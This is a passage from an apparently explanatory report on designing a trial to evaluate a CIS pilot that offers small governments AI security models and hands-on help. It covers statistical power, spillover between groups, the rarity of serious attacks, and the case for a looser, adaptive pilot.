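| Real reduction in days to fix | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 12% |
| 10 days | 34% |
| 18 days | 79% |
| 25 days | 97% |

CIS would need about 500 organizations to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 5 days. A small trial could therefore find no significant difference even if the help worked.

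The trial also couldn't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the hands-on help. An experienced helper might speed up repairs almost as much without Daybreak. CIS could add a third group that gets the models without hands-on help, but each group would then have only about 13 organizations, so differences would have to be even larger for the trial to detect them reliably.

Help could also spread to the waiting group. If an early participant persuaded a supplier to patch its permit software, counties in the waiting group would get the patch too. A shared contractor might correct both groups' pump controllers. Either would make the pilot look less effective than it was. Waiting governments can also buy Daybreak Blue at half price, so CIS should ask them to report whether they do.

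Choosing by lot makes the two groups comparable, but the 40 volunteers might still not be typical of small governments, so CIS would need to recruit carefully.

### Why it could not measure a fall in attacks

Residents care most about whether attackers shut off their water or steal their bank details, but successful attacks are too rare for a small trial to compare. Suppose 4% of small governments suffer a serious attack each year, or about 1% in three months. The waiting group of 20 would average 0.2 attacks during the trial, and the early group would average 0.1 if the pilot's help halved the risk. The chance of no attacks in either group would be about 74%.

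If CIS reports that none of its participants suffered a serious attack, that would be weak evidence that the pilot helped. At the same invented rate, 40 organizations without help would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through three months without one.

A trial would need about 2,300 organizations for a full year, about 40% of the MS-ISAC's membership in June, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2% in the share attacked each year. Half of them would have to wait a year for help, which would be hard to justify while attackers were active. Researchers would also have to find the attacks, and a town without monitoring might not notice an intruder. The organizations that got help might even report more attacks than the waiting group because they had better monitoring.

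The number of days taken to fix a flaw is a reasonable substitute because attackers can't use a flaw once it is fixed. The connection is still uncertain, because a county could halve its repair time on minor website flaws and still lose its payroll system to an attacker with a stolen password.

### The case for a looser pilot

A trial works best if the help stays roughly the same throughout, but a new program may need to change its help every week. If helpers found in the first month that three water districts could not build test copies of their systems, it would make sense to switch those districts to reviews of their settings and cellular modems. In a strict trial, that change would make it harder to tell which kind of help the results came from.

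The Australian Treasury's reasons for running a pilot include understanding how a program works in practice and testing whether it is feasible. It suggests that "developmental evaluation", which looks for useful lessons and makes quick changes during delivery, may suit some pilots. The researchers' guide similarly says that pilots are usually too small to test hypotheses but are useful for improving measurement and working out logistics. CIS's plan for a varied group of participants fits this approach well. A tribal government, a school district and a state agency could each run into a different obstacle, and one example may be enough to show that an obstacle exists.

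Another argument for a looser pilot is that making 20 governments wait three months could leave security flaws unfixed. This objection is strong if CIS and OpenAI have enough people to help all 40 at once. If they can help only 20 at a time, half have to wait anyway, and choosing by lot is as fair a way as any to decide who goes first.

CIS could also combine the two approaches. It could spend the first two months working with perhaps eight varied organizations, changing the help as needed, and then use the improved version in a trial with 40 others. The first eight would not count toward the comparison, but they would show which records a busy technician can keep.

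Even a loosely designed pilot needs to record each participant's unfixed security flaws, repair times and Controls score before the help begins. A county might be able to reconstruct some repair dates later from emails and task lists, but it would have much more trouble working out how many hours its technician had spent on each repair.
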